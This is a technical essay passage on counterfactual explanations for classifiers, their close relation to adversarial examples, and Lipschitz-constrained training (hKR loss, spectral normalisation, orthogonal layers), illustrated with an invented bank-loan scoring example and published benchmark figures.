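At k = 1, the score depends on income alone, so the counterfactual raises income by one standard deviation and leaves savings unchanged. This is the least realistic answer in the table, although it sounds sensible. The counterfactuals at k = 0.1 and k = 10 are equally far from the line, but following the first would take the applicant about halfway to the approved customers, while following the second would leave them among the refused.

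The sensitive classifier's counterfactual is therefore so close because the slope is steep, and it leaves the data because of the slope's direction. A Lipschitz constant of 1.005 keeps the boundary far away but still allows an x' that is 7 standard deviations off the line. This example is extreme, since real features are seldom so strongly correlated, but it shows that a realistic counterfactual requires the score to rise in the direction that separates the two groups, as well as a low constant. Training that rewards large margins under a Lipschitz limit favours this direction, because weight on b adds almost nothing to anyone's margin.

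The L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend doesn't solve the problem. With the sensitive classifier, the nearest counterfactual raises income alone by 0.182, which still puts the applicant more than 6 standard deviations off the line. With the smooth classifier, the applicant needs two more units in total, and every way of dividing them between income and savings has the same L1 distance. The point (1, −1), about 71 standard deviations off the line, is therefore as good a solution as (0, 0).

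Ordinary training may do little to correct the weight on b. When gradient descent fits a linear score, each update to the weights is a sum of multiples of the training records. If b were exactly zero in every record, its weight would keep its random starting value throughout training. Because b is never above 0.05, its weight does change, but the updates are small.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a related result for neural networks with one hidden layer. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, the trained network can have a large gradient at right angles to it. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger this gradient is. A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the decision changes nearby, because the slope may soon flatten out. It does guarantee this for the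 bank's linear scores, because their slope is the same everywhere.

Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble with real networks has this cause. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) describes several competing explanations. Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to tilted decision boundaries that lie just outside the data. The sensitive classifier fits that description, since its boundary meets the line of customers at an angle of less than 6 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If this is right, some counterfactuals will look meaningless to a person even though the data support them.

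### The same search for another purpose

DeepFool, an algorithm for finding adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". They noted that the standard attacks tend to make small changes to many variables, which people find hard to use as explanations, and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They therefore warned that a solution must come from a "possible world". The problem persists for images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that an adversarial image often meets the validity and proximity requirements and fails only on plausibility.

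In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap. For the theory, they assumed that the score is linear near x and used squared Euclidean distance. They also put λ on the distance term, so a small λ in their version corresponds to a large one in Wachter's. With a target score of 0, Wachter's search and DeepFool both move x along the weight vector w, and their results converge as λ approaches zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard method, moves x by c·w, where c is a setting of the attack. It ends at the same point as DeepFool if c = −f(x)/|w|².

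For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactual and each adversarial example. They conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are more alike when x starts near the decision boundary. But the bounds can be very loose. For the sensitive classifier with λ = 1, Wachter's point and DeepFool's are about 0.0014 apart, while the bound is about 14. As λ approaches zero, the actual distance shrinks to zero but the bound grows without limit.

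Pawelczyk and colleagues ran experiments on three real datasets. Adult has records of 48,842 people and is used to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS describes 10,000 criminal defendants, and German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, then changed unfavourable predictions to favourable ones. They plotted the distances between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, and none exceeded its bound. This is weak evidence that the two are similar, because a bound can be thousands of times larger than the distance, and for a linear model the proof already guarantees that the distance stays within the bound.

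Their rank correlations are more informative. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method changed them, then measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 no relation. They included two methods that search among the codes of a generator to keep the results realistic: C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, and the natural adversarial example method, or NAE. The average correlations for the neural networks were:

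| Counterfactual method | Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | COMPAS | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Wachter's search | Adult | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C-CHVAE | Adult | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

A method's output thus depends more on whether it uses a generator than on whether it was designed to explain a model or attack it. The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and NAE is expected, because their objectives are identical when every feature is free to change and they shared a generator in these experiments.

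None of this shows that the counterfactuals were unrealistic. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods with one another, and did not check whether each favourable prediction was correct. In the bank example, DeepFool and Wachter's search return the same point for each classifier, (−0.891, −1.089) for the sensitive one and (0, 0) for the smooth one. An attack algorithm can return a fairly reasonable point if the classifier is reasonable. The two methods also gave exactly the same points on Pawelczyk and colleagues' artificial dataset. Its two groups are centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), like the bank's customers, but each is a round cloud with no thin direction for a search to exploit.

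### Whether the true label changes

If the same search produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, something outside the search has to distinguish them. Freiesleben argues that the choice of distance does not, since people choose distances to suit their aims. An attacker may even prefer realistic inputs because they are harder to detect. Freiesleben instead distinguishes them by the true label, the class an input really belongs to. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. In the doctoral thesis *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2022), Freiesleben summarizes this by saying that an adversarial example changes the prediction but not the underlying quantity the model is meant to predict.

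The argument for this distinction starts from a hypothetical image classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, one could still search for the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, and the result would be a 3 changed enough to really be a 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier has labeled it correctly.

In another example from Freiesleben, a model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans, so an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they have. This changes the prediction but doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay.

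For the invented bank, the true label is whether the applicant would repay, and suppose this depends only on a, which measures income and savings together. The sensitive classifier's counterfactual raises a from −1.414 to −1.400, so the applicant is still as poor a risk as the other refused customers. The approval is a mistake, which makes x' an adversarial example as well as the nearest counterfactual. The smooth classifier's counterfactual raises a to 0. Whether that person would repay depends on where the real dividing line lies between −1.11 and 1.11, a range in which the bank has no customers. If the line is at 0.5, approving (0, 0) is also a mistake.

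Applying the distinction therefore requires an assumption about people who are missing from the data. Freiesleben recognises that some unrealistic inputs have no true label, so they cannot be adversarial examples. This may be true of an image of random dots, but it is less convincing for the applicant, because someone could earn £1,089 more, spend £356 of their savings and then either repay a loan or default. The bank has never seen anyone seven standard deviations off the line, but such a person could still exist.

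Freiesleben expects the search to produce adversarial examples mainly for images. Image classifiers are trained on only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a nearby input with a different label probably lies where they are unreliable. Tables have fewer features, and changing only one or two often preserves the links between them. The bank's data have only two features, but these are so closely tied that changing either one alone breaks the link.

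The second condition in Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual is that x' must be as close to x as possible. Without it, the explanation may include unnecessary changes. For example, an applicant might read that a higher income and a different gender would have led to a loan, when the higher income alone would have been enough. But for the sensitive classifier, this condition also excludes (0, 0), which gets the loan too and is better advice than the nearest point because it is far more realistic.

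### What an auditor can learn from an unrealistic answer

The sensitive classifier approves an applicant at (−0.891, −1.089), so the explanation is true of the model even if it is bad advice. *P²CE* (2026) argues that absurd scenarios contain no relevant information about a model and are no use for action. It is right that they are no use for action, but saying they contain no relevant information is too strong.

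For a linear score, the shortest Euclidean step is parallel to the weights. An auditor who sees income rise by 0.109 and savings fall by 0.089 can infer that the weights are in the ratio 11 to −9, and so that the bank penalises saving. Accuracy on past customers could never reveal this fault because it affected none of them, but it could harm new customers. Suppose an inheritance raises the savings of someone with an average income to one standard deviation above average. The smooth classifier gives them a score of 0.71 and approves the loan, while the sensitive classifier gives them −6.4 and refuses. Freiesleben likewise considers counterfactuals that receive the wrong class useful for contesting decisions and finding bugs.

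The bank has its own reason to want this information, because every refused customer in its records is within about 0.22 of an approval by the sensitive classifier. Any of them could get a loan through a small change that hardly affects their ability to repay. In the thesis, Freiesleben argues that recommendations should help people improve their qualifications instead of gaming the predictor, so x' can be harmful as advice to a customer even when it is useful to an auditor.

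A method that returned only realistic points could hide the fault. If it searched only along the line where income equals savings, it would find (0, 0) for both classifiers, and the auditor could not tell them apart. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) make a similar point when they distinguish plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned about the desired class. They warn that a method can find plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. They therefore try to fix the model itself, using counterfactuals during training so that faithful explanations become more plausible. In their experiments, this reduced implausibility by 90% in the best case.

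## Training the classifier under a Lipschitz bound

Another way to fix the model itself is to limit how fast its score can change. For a linear score like the bank's, dividing the weights by the length of the weight vector is enough. A neural network has many layers, and computing its overall Lipschitz constant is intractable, so engineers limit each layer separately.

### Keeping every layer within the limit

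Suppose a first layer g₁ has a Lipschitz constant of L₁ and a second layer g₂ has a constant of L₂. For any two inputs x and z,

|g₂(g₁(x)) − g₂(g₁(z))| ≤ L₂·|g₁(x) − g₁(z)| ≤ L₂·L₁·|x − z|.

The layers' Lipschitz constants multiply, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each could stretch a small difference between two inputs by a factor of 58. If no layer has a constant above 1, neither does the whole network.

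Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix W, add constants and apply a simple function called an activation. Adding constants doesn't affect distances. The Lipschitz constant of the multiplication is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. This equals the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalisation divides W by this number.

Engineers usually estimate the spectral norm of a weight matrix W, the most it can stretch any vector of length 1, by power iteration. They start with a random vector, multiply it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is the length of W times the current vector. For a matrix that triples one feature and leaves another unchanged, starting with equal weight on both features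 gives successive estimates of 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998, which approach the true value of 3.

The estimates approach the true value from below. Dividing W by the first estimate, 2.236, would give a layer whose constant is 1.34. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that an underestimate of L inflates the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary. A real counterfactual could then lie within the computed distance |f(x)|/L, which is supposed to contain none. They recommend bounding the norm from above instead, as Gram iteration does.

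Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch differences between inputs, but not how much it can shrink them, so a deep network can become much flatter than the bound requires. Suppose one layer doubles income and halves savings, and the next does the reverse. Together they change nothing, although the product of their Lipschitz constants is 4. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by 2, which makes both layers 1-Lipschitz, but together they now shrink every distance to a quarter of its original length.

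Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every length. The Björck algorithm turns W into an orthogonal matrix by repeatedly replacing it with

W + ½·W(I − WᵀW),

where I is the identity matrix. This changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Spectral normalisation often comes first, because the method needs singular values that are not too large. A cheaper option is to add a penalty to the training loss when W is not orthogonal, but this leaves the weights only close to orthogonal and gives no strict guarantee.

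The activations also need a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition but discards differences between negative inputs. GroupSort2 sorts the numbers within each pair, so that (5, 2) becomes (2, 5). Because it only changes their order, it preserves the vector's norm.

The absolute value function shows why the choice of activation function matters. A network can turn a number x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair in ascending order, then subtract the first number from the second and divide by √2. Each of these three steps has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the result is |x|. If the network uses ReLU instead of sorting and adds the two numbers instead of subtracting, the result is |x|/2, which has half the slope that the bound allows. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with suitably limited weights and GroupSort can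 approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Distance in the proof is the largest change in any one feature, and they caution that the result does not immediately carry over to Euclidean distance.

Many modern networks also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output to give x + g(x). The Lipschitz constants of the two terms add, so the sum can have a constant of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz, and ten such blocks could reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library for building 1-Lipschitz networks, offers several replacements. One is the weighted average αx + (1 − α)g(x), with α between 0 and 1, whose constant is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. Another applies g to half of the numbers in x and leaves the other half unchanged.

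Some residual layers even make ReLU work well. The CPL layer computes

x − 2·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)/|W|²,

where b is a list of constants and |W| is the spectral norm. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|, which has the full slope that the simpler ReLU network could not reach.

Other common parts of a network can break the bound. Batch normalisation divides by the spread of the values, which can magnify small differences, so 1-Lipschitz networks subtract the mean but skip the division. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Published designs can also contain mistakes. Boissin and colleagues tested existing components and found that an activation that was supposed to be 1-Lipschitz had a constant of √2, so using it ten times could raise the network's constant to 32.

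### Why a constant of 1 is not enough

Dividing any trained classifier's score by its Lipschitz constant makes the score 1-Lipschitz without constrained training, but leaves every decision and every nearest counterfactual unchanged. Limiting the constant therefore cannot, by itself, make counterfactuals more realistic.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use the same argument to defend 1-Lipschitz networks against the claim that they are less accurate. If every classifier has a 1-Lipschitz version that makes the same decisions, the bound rules out no decision boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy on these labels. Random labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, so a counterfactual from this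 network would explain nothing about a picture's subject, even though the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

A network can satisfy the bound and classify well without keeping its boundary at a useful distance from the inputs. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a 1-Lipschitz network that correctly classifies 91.5% of the test pictures in the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Its scores could not guarantee, for any of these pictures, that the decision would stay the same under every change of Euclidean length 36/255, or about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Raising one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels makes a change of that length. The scores are too close together to rule out a counterfactual at that distance, but this does not mean that every picture has one.

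A large score difference guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 picture. The predicted class leads the runner-up by 10.2, but this lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network on the same picture, the scores guarantee that the predicted class stays the same within a distance of about 0.24.

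The bound becomes useful when the training loss also rewards large score differences. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, a point with a score of 1.4 is at least 1.4 from the boundary, so the only way to increase the scores is to place the boundary further from the data.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, falls as correct scores grow, so in an unconstrained network, multiplying the score by 10 lowers the loss on correctly classified records without moving the boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving this loss to zero makes the Lipschitz constant grow without limit. When they trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while its accuracy on new digits stayed at about 99%.

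A 1-Lipschitz network cannot reduce cross-entropy in this way, but training still depends on τ, a number that multiplies the score before the loss is computed. Multiplying by τ has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. Training with a large τ favours accuracy, even if the boundary passes close to many records, whereas a small τ favours large score differences, even if some records end up on the wrong side. Most software sets τ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues attribute to this part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported for 1-Lipschitz networks.

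### The hKR loss

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier and colleagues use a loss that rewards large differences directly. The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, or hKR loss, gives each record a label y, which is +1 for approved customers and −1 for refused ones in the bank's case. It is

mean of f over refused − mean of f over approved + h × mean of max(0, m − y·f(x)),

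where m is the margin and h is the weight of the last term, the hinge term.

The first two terms reduce the loss as the average scores of the two groups move apart. Moving a customer by a distance d can change a 1-Lipschitz score by at most d, so the gap between the averages is at most the average distance we would have to move the refused customers to match the approved ones. The largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance that achieves this match, known as the Wasserstein distance between the groups.

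These two terms don't determine where the threshold should be. Adding 100 to every score leaves their difference unchanged, but the bank would then approve everyone. Choosing a better threshold afterwards may not help, because Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some classes that don't overlap, every threshold misclassifies almost half the records.

The hinge term deals with this by penalizing each record separately. It adds nothing if the score is at least m on the correct side of zero, and otherwise adds the shortfall. With m = 1, an approved customer with a score of 0.3 has a shortfall of 0.7, and a refused customer with the same score has a shortfall of 1.3.

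We compare the smooth score, a, with the sensitive score, a + 10b, where a is again a customer's position along the line and b is their distance from it. We assume that m = 1 and h = 10, that the bank has equally many approved and refused customers, and that b averages zero in each group.

The smooth classifier's average score is −1.414 for refused customers and 1.414 for approved ones, so the first two terms give −2.83. Every score is at least 1.11 away from zero on the correct side, so the hinge term is zero and the total is −2.83.

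The sensitive score must be divided by its Lipschitz constant, 10.05, to satisfy the bound. Its averages shrink to −0.141 and 0.141, so the first two terms add up to only −0.28. Every customer now falls short of the margin, by 0.859 on average, so the hinge term adds 8.59. The total is about 8.3, much worse than the smooth classifier's, although both classify every customer correctly.

| Score | First two terms | Hinge term × 10 | hKR loss |
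|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth: a | −2.83 | 0 | −2.83 |
| Slightly tilted: (a + 0.1b)/1.005 | −2.81 | 0 | −2.81 |
| Sensitive, rescaled: (a + 10b)/10.05 | −0.28 | 8.59 | 8.31 |

The loss has this effect only when combined with the bound. Without the division by 10.05, the sensitive classifier's average scores would be as far apart as the smooth classifier's, and only a few customers would fall short of the margin, so its loss would be nearly as low. If the network could multiply its score by any number, the loss would have no minimum. Multiplying the smooth score by ten gives a loss of −28.3, and multiplying it by a hundred gives −283.

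A network trained to almost the best possible loss can still produce unrealistic counterfactuals. The slightly tilted score in the middle row has a loss only half a percent worse than the smooth classifier's, yet its nearest counterfactual is still 7 standard deviations off the line. Bounded training removes steep slopes that contribute little to the margin, but removing a shallow one barely lowers the loss.

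The loss doesn't determine the exact threshold either. Adding 0.1 to the smooth score leaves the loss at −2.83, because every customer still clears the margin. But it moves the boundary, so the applicant would need slightly less income and savings.

### What the gradient gives at the optimum

Serrurier and colleagues prove two results about a score f* that minimises the hKR loss exactly. Both use an optimal transport plan, which pairs members of the two classes so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The hinge term changes this problem slightly, so that the plan can weight some records more than others.

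The first result concerns direction. For almost every record x, its partner z in the other class is at

z = x − t·∇f*(x)

for some number t, where ∇f*(x) is the gradient of the score at x. The number t is positive for approved records and negative for refused ones.

This is because the optimal score differs between partners x and z by exactly |x − z|, the most that a 1-Lipschitz function permits. The score must therefore change at the maximum rate of 1 along the whole straight line between them, since a slower stretch would require a faster one elsewhere. The gradient cannot be longer than 1, so it has to point along that line.

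The second result adds that

x' = x − f*(x)·∇f*(x)

lies on the decision boundary, provided the two classes are separate and the margin is small enough. Suppose x is an approved record with a score of 0.8, whose partner has a negative score. On the way from x to the partner, the score falls by 1 for every unit of distance, so it reaches zero after exactly 0.8 units. No boundary point can be closer because the score is 1-Lipschitz. The formula therefore gives the nearest counterfactual, and the search that Wachter's method needs becomes a single step.

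The paper's condition for this result is m < 2ε, where ε is the smallest distance between the two classes. That condition looks too loose, because a 1-Lipschitz score can be m at one point and −m at another only if the points are at least 2m apart. If m is above ε/2, misclassifying a few records near the other class may give a lower loss than reducing the scores of many others. The hinge weight must also be large enough, because a weight of zero brings back the poor classifiers that Béthune and colleagues describe. The bank meets the stricter condition, m ≤ ε/2, since its classes are 2.23 apart and the margin is 1.

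The smooth classifier is in fact optimal if the bank's two groups have the same shape. Moving every refused customer straight along the line to the matching approved one takes 2.83 units on average, which equals the gap between the average scores, so no 1-Lipschitz score can have a larger gap. For the applicant at (−1, −1), the score is −1.414 and the gradient is (0.707, 0.707), so

x' = (−1, −1) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, 0).

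This is the point that the earlier search found, and it is on the boundary.

However, a counterfactual can land on the boundary and still be unrealistic. For the rescaled sensitive classifier, the applicant's score is −0.141 and the gradient also has length 1, so the formula leads to (−0.891, −1.089), which is exactly on that classifier's boundary but off the line of customers. More generally, Béthune and colleagues show that the formula works for the signed distance function of a boundary, which gives each input its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Even an absurd boundary has such a function. The smooth classifier differs because, as the first result showed, its gradient points towards real customers of the other class.

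The results don't determine how far to go in that direction. The boundary is always on the way to the partner, so |t| is at least |f*(x)|, but the score of x alone doesn't determine how much larger |t| is. For the applicant, the partner might be (1, 1), which is 2.83 away. If all the customers were exactly on the line, every pairing would have the same total distance and fit the same optimal score, so the partner could be any approved customer between 2.53 and 3.13 away.

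Serrurier and colleagues therefore chose the distance by hand for their pictures. They used x − t·f(x)·∇f(x), where t is now a multiple of the distance to the boundary, and set t to 5, 10 or 20 for many of the face pictures. For the bank's applicant, t = 2 gives (1, 1), a typical approved customer, but t = 10 gives (9, 9), nine standard deviations above average on both features. Trained networks may need large values of t because their gradients can be shorter than 1, in which case the score understates the distance to the boundary.

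A transport plan also minimises the total distance, not each person's distance, so someone's partner may be further away than the nearest member of the other class if the plan pairs that member with someone else. Serrurier and colleagues regard the partner as a counterfactual in its own right, following earlier work which proves that transport plans sometimes agree with counterfactuals from a causal model. This agreement depends on how the data were generated, and training with the hKR loss does not establish it.

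All of this assumes an exact optimum, which training on real data only approximates. Serrurier and colleagues illustrate the theory with two classes shaped like nested snowflakes in the plane, where the steps from a trained network end on the network's boundary, as predicted. They say experiments suggest the second result probably holds for overlapping classes too, but they do not prove it.

### Testing the explanations

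Serrurier and colleagues tested networks trained with this loss on four image datasets: FashionMNIST (clothes), CelebA (celebrity faces), Cat vs Dog, and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They compared each network with an ordinary one of similar size and layout.

Their measurements concern saliency maps, which show how strongly the score responds to each pixel. The simplest kind of saliency map is the size of the gradient at every pixel. Fidelity measures whether the map is right about which pixels matter. The test replaces groups of pixels with random values and calculates the correlation between their total importance on the map and the fall in the score. Instability measures how much the ranking of pixels changes between nearby images, so lower is better. For simple gradient maps, the results were:

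| Dataset | Fidelity, hKR network | Fidelity, ordinary network | Instability, hKR network | Instability, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The hKR network did better on every dataset, though its advantage in fidelity on Cat vs Dog was small. Both measures depend on correlations, and dividing a score by a constant does not change its correlations, so simple rescaling cannot explain the improvement. The fidelity scores are still low for a measure whose maximum is 1.

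Another comparison used ClickMe, a collection of images on which people have marked the parts that matter for recognising an object. A score of 1 means that a network's map agrees with people's choices as well as people agree with one another. The hKR network scored 0.54, and a larger version scored 0.57. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.33, and a ResNet50 trained to match human choices scored 0.44. The larger hKR network had the highest score in a comparison with more than 100 other networks.

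These results are good evidence that the gradients of hKR networks are more meaningful, but they don't show that the Lipschitz bound is the cause. The ordinary networks also had different activations, used batch normalisation and were trained with cross-entropy. A fairer test of the bound would change one of these at a time.

The measurements also don't test the counterfactuals themselves. A saliency map can highlight the right part of a face even if moving along the gradient produces an impossible face. Serrurier and colleagues judge the counterfactuals by eye, using selected images. They report no figures for how often x' receives the desired class, how far it is from x, or how well it fits the real images of that class. In the selected images, mouths open and close and moustaches appear, which is more than the faint noise that usually changes an ordinary network's decision. Serrurier and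 colleagues acknowledge that methods using image generators give more realistic results.

The counterfactuals were weaker on ImageNet, and Serrurier and colleagues report in the appendix that the network doesn't produce significant ones there. They suggest that a transport plan is hard to define for every pair of 1,000 classes. The training settings may also have contributed. The margin was 18 with a hinge weight of 10 for Cat vs Dog, but 0.05 with a hinge weight of 500 for ImageNet. The pixel values were not rescaled to between 0 and 1. If they kept their usual 256 levels, a margin of 0.05 is equivalent to changing one pixel by a twentieth of a level. Such a small margin requires almost no distance from the boundary, although the rest of the loss still favors larger differences.

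Results on the four datasets also provide little evidence about the bank's problem. A picture has thousands of pixels whose individual changes mean nothing to a person, while a loan record has a few features with very different units. The Euclidean distance in the theory would therefore depend on how the bank scales income and savings, as the distance in Wachter's method does.

### The price in accuracy and training time

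On Cat vs Dog, the hKR network was 96% accurate, compared with 98% for the ordinary one. On ImageNet, it reached 67%, compared with 75%, and an hKR network with twice as many weights reached 70%. On FashionMNIST, the hKR network lost no accuracy, but only after Serrurier and colleagues changed how the loss function handles more than two classes, which raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.6%.

The loss of accuracy on individual labels can be larger than the average loss. On CelebA, the ordinary network recognised 93% of the slightly open mouths and 94% of the closed ones, while the hKR network recognised 80% and 89%. This is one of the labels that the paper uses to illustrate its counterfactuals. The result for moustaches, which are rare in the data, was mixed. The ordinary network found only 47% of them but was right about 99% of the faces without one, while the hKR network found 86% but was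 right about only 76% of the faces without one.

More recent papers usually report provable accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. Provable accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its scores guarantee that no counterfactual lies within a chosen distance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion weights, much larger than earlier ones. The table compares them with BRONet, an earlier design, and with two networks that use adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC). The two AOC networks are the same size and differ mainly in the setting of the loss.

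| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Provable accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC, set for accuracy | ImageNet | 68.2% | 0% |
| AOC, set for robustness | ImageNet | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| BRONet, extra training images | ImageNet | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, two billion weights | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra training images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

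Quoting accuracy alone can be misleading. The AOC network with 68.2% accuracy satisfies the same bound as the one with 42.1%, but its scores don't guarantee even a very short distance to a counterfactual. Much of a 1-Lipschitz network's loss in accuracy comes from keeping the boundary away from the data, and this loss grows with the distance. When Hu and colleagues trained for a distance of 1 instead of 36/255, their best ImageNet network had an accuracy of 41.0% and a provable accuracy of 22.4%.

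More training data reduces the accuracy lost to the Lipschitz bound. The extra images for CIFAR-10 came from an image generator, and without them larger versions of LipNeXt had lower provable accuracy. Brau and colleagues report an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to provable accuracy. A bank cannot easily double its number of past customers, and artificial customer records would help only if they preserved the links between features that make a counterfactual realistic.

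Training time has become a smaller obstacle. Serrurier and colleagues' networks took three to six times as long to train as ordinary ones, though they were about as fast to use afterwards. Much of the extra time goes into making the weights orthogonal again after every update. This is especially slow for convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, because one filter corresponds to a very large matrix. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* compares several methods on ResNet-34, a standard image network. With 128 images per update, two older methods took 4.3 and 4.9 times as long as ordinary convolutions, while adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) took 1.75 times as long. With 512, AOC was only 13% slower than ordinary convolutions, because the time needed to make the weights orthogonal doesn't depend on the number of images.

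Hu and colleagues' network replaces convolutions with two steps. It shifts parts of the image sideways, up and down, which preserves lengths, and then mixes the results using orthogonal matrices. Each update multiplies a matrix by a close approximation of a small rotation, so the matrix stays almost orthogonal, and an exact correction after every pass through the data removes the remaining error. On a machine with eight graphics processors, a network with one billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million weights. These papers measure accuracy, provable distances and speed, but none tests whether the counterfactuals have become more realistic.

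## Bi-Lipschitz maps and why the lower bound matters

A network can satisfy an upper limit on how fast its output changes and still ignore part of its input. The bank's smooth classifier ignores b, a customer's distance from the line where income equals savings. Suppose the bank adds a check that compares each proposed counterfactual with its real customers but uses only the feature a. The point (0, 0) has average income and savings. The point (5, −5) has income five standard deviations above average and savings five below, which is absurd in the bank's data. Both points have a = 0, so any check that relies on a alone gives the same result for both.

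Researchers call this feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* with a network that squeezes a plane almost onto a line. A point far from both classes then overlaps with the training data in feature space.

The lower bound in a bi-Lipschitz condition rules this out. The map (a, 0.5b) keeps a and halves b, so it has α = 0.5 and β = 1. The two points are 7.07 apart as inputs and 3.54 apart as features.

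A search for counterfactuals could use such features by adding a penalty to Wachter's objective when x' looks unfamiliar. One simple measure of familiarity is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the features of x' and those of the most similar customer. It equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If the customers are treated as lying exactly on the line, the values are:

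| Point (income, savings) | Familiarity using a only | Familiarity using (a, 0.5b) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), average on both features | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| (5, −5), the absurd point | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| (−0.891, −1.089), the sensitive classifier's counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.998 |

The lower bound exposes the absurd point but does almost nothing about the sensitive classifier's counterfactual, which is only 0.14 from the line, even though that is 7 standard deviations. The penalty would even be lower for that counterfactual than for (0, 0), which lies in the empty gap between the two groups. Preserving ordinary distances therefore helps only if ordinary distance is a good guide to what is realistic, which it isn't for the bank.

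That such a penalty would improve counterfactuals remains an inference, because papers on these feature maps mostly test something else.

A network may drop b because b doesn't help to separate the classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that some training objectives also reward collapse. Their networks end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training data. The objective, which training minimizes, includes the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between records. For two records with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Its logarithm is −0.29 at s = 0.5 and −3.9 at s = 0.99, and it falls without limit as s approaches 1. Moving different records onto the same features therefore improves the objective.

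### Building a map with both bounds

The simplest remedy is a training penalty that pushes the length of the gradient toward a fixed value. It is easy to add but guarantees nothing, and van Amersfoort and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight. They use skip connections with spectral normalisation instead.

A block with a skip connection computes x + g(x). Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, with c below 1. For two inputs x and z,

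|x + g(x) − z − g(z)| ≥ |x − z| − |g(x) − g(z)| ≥ (1 − c)·|x − z|.

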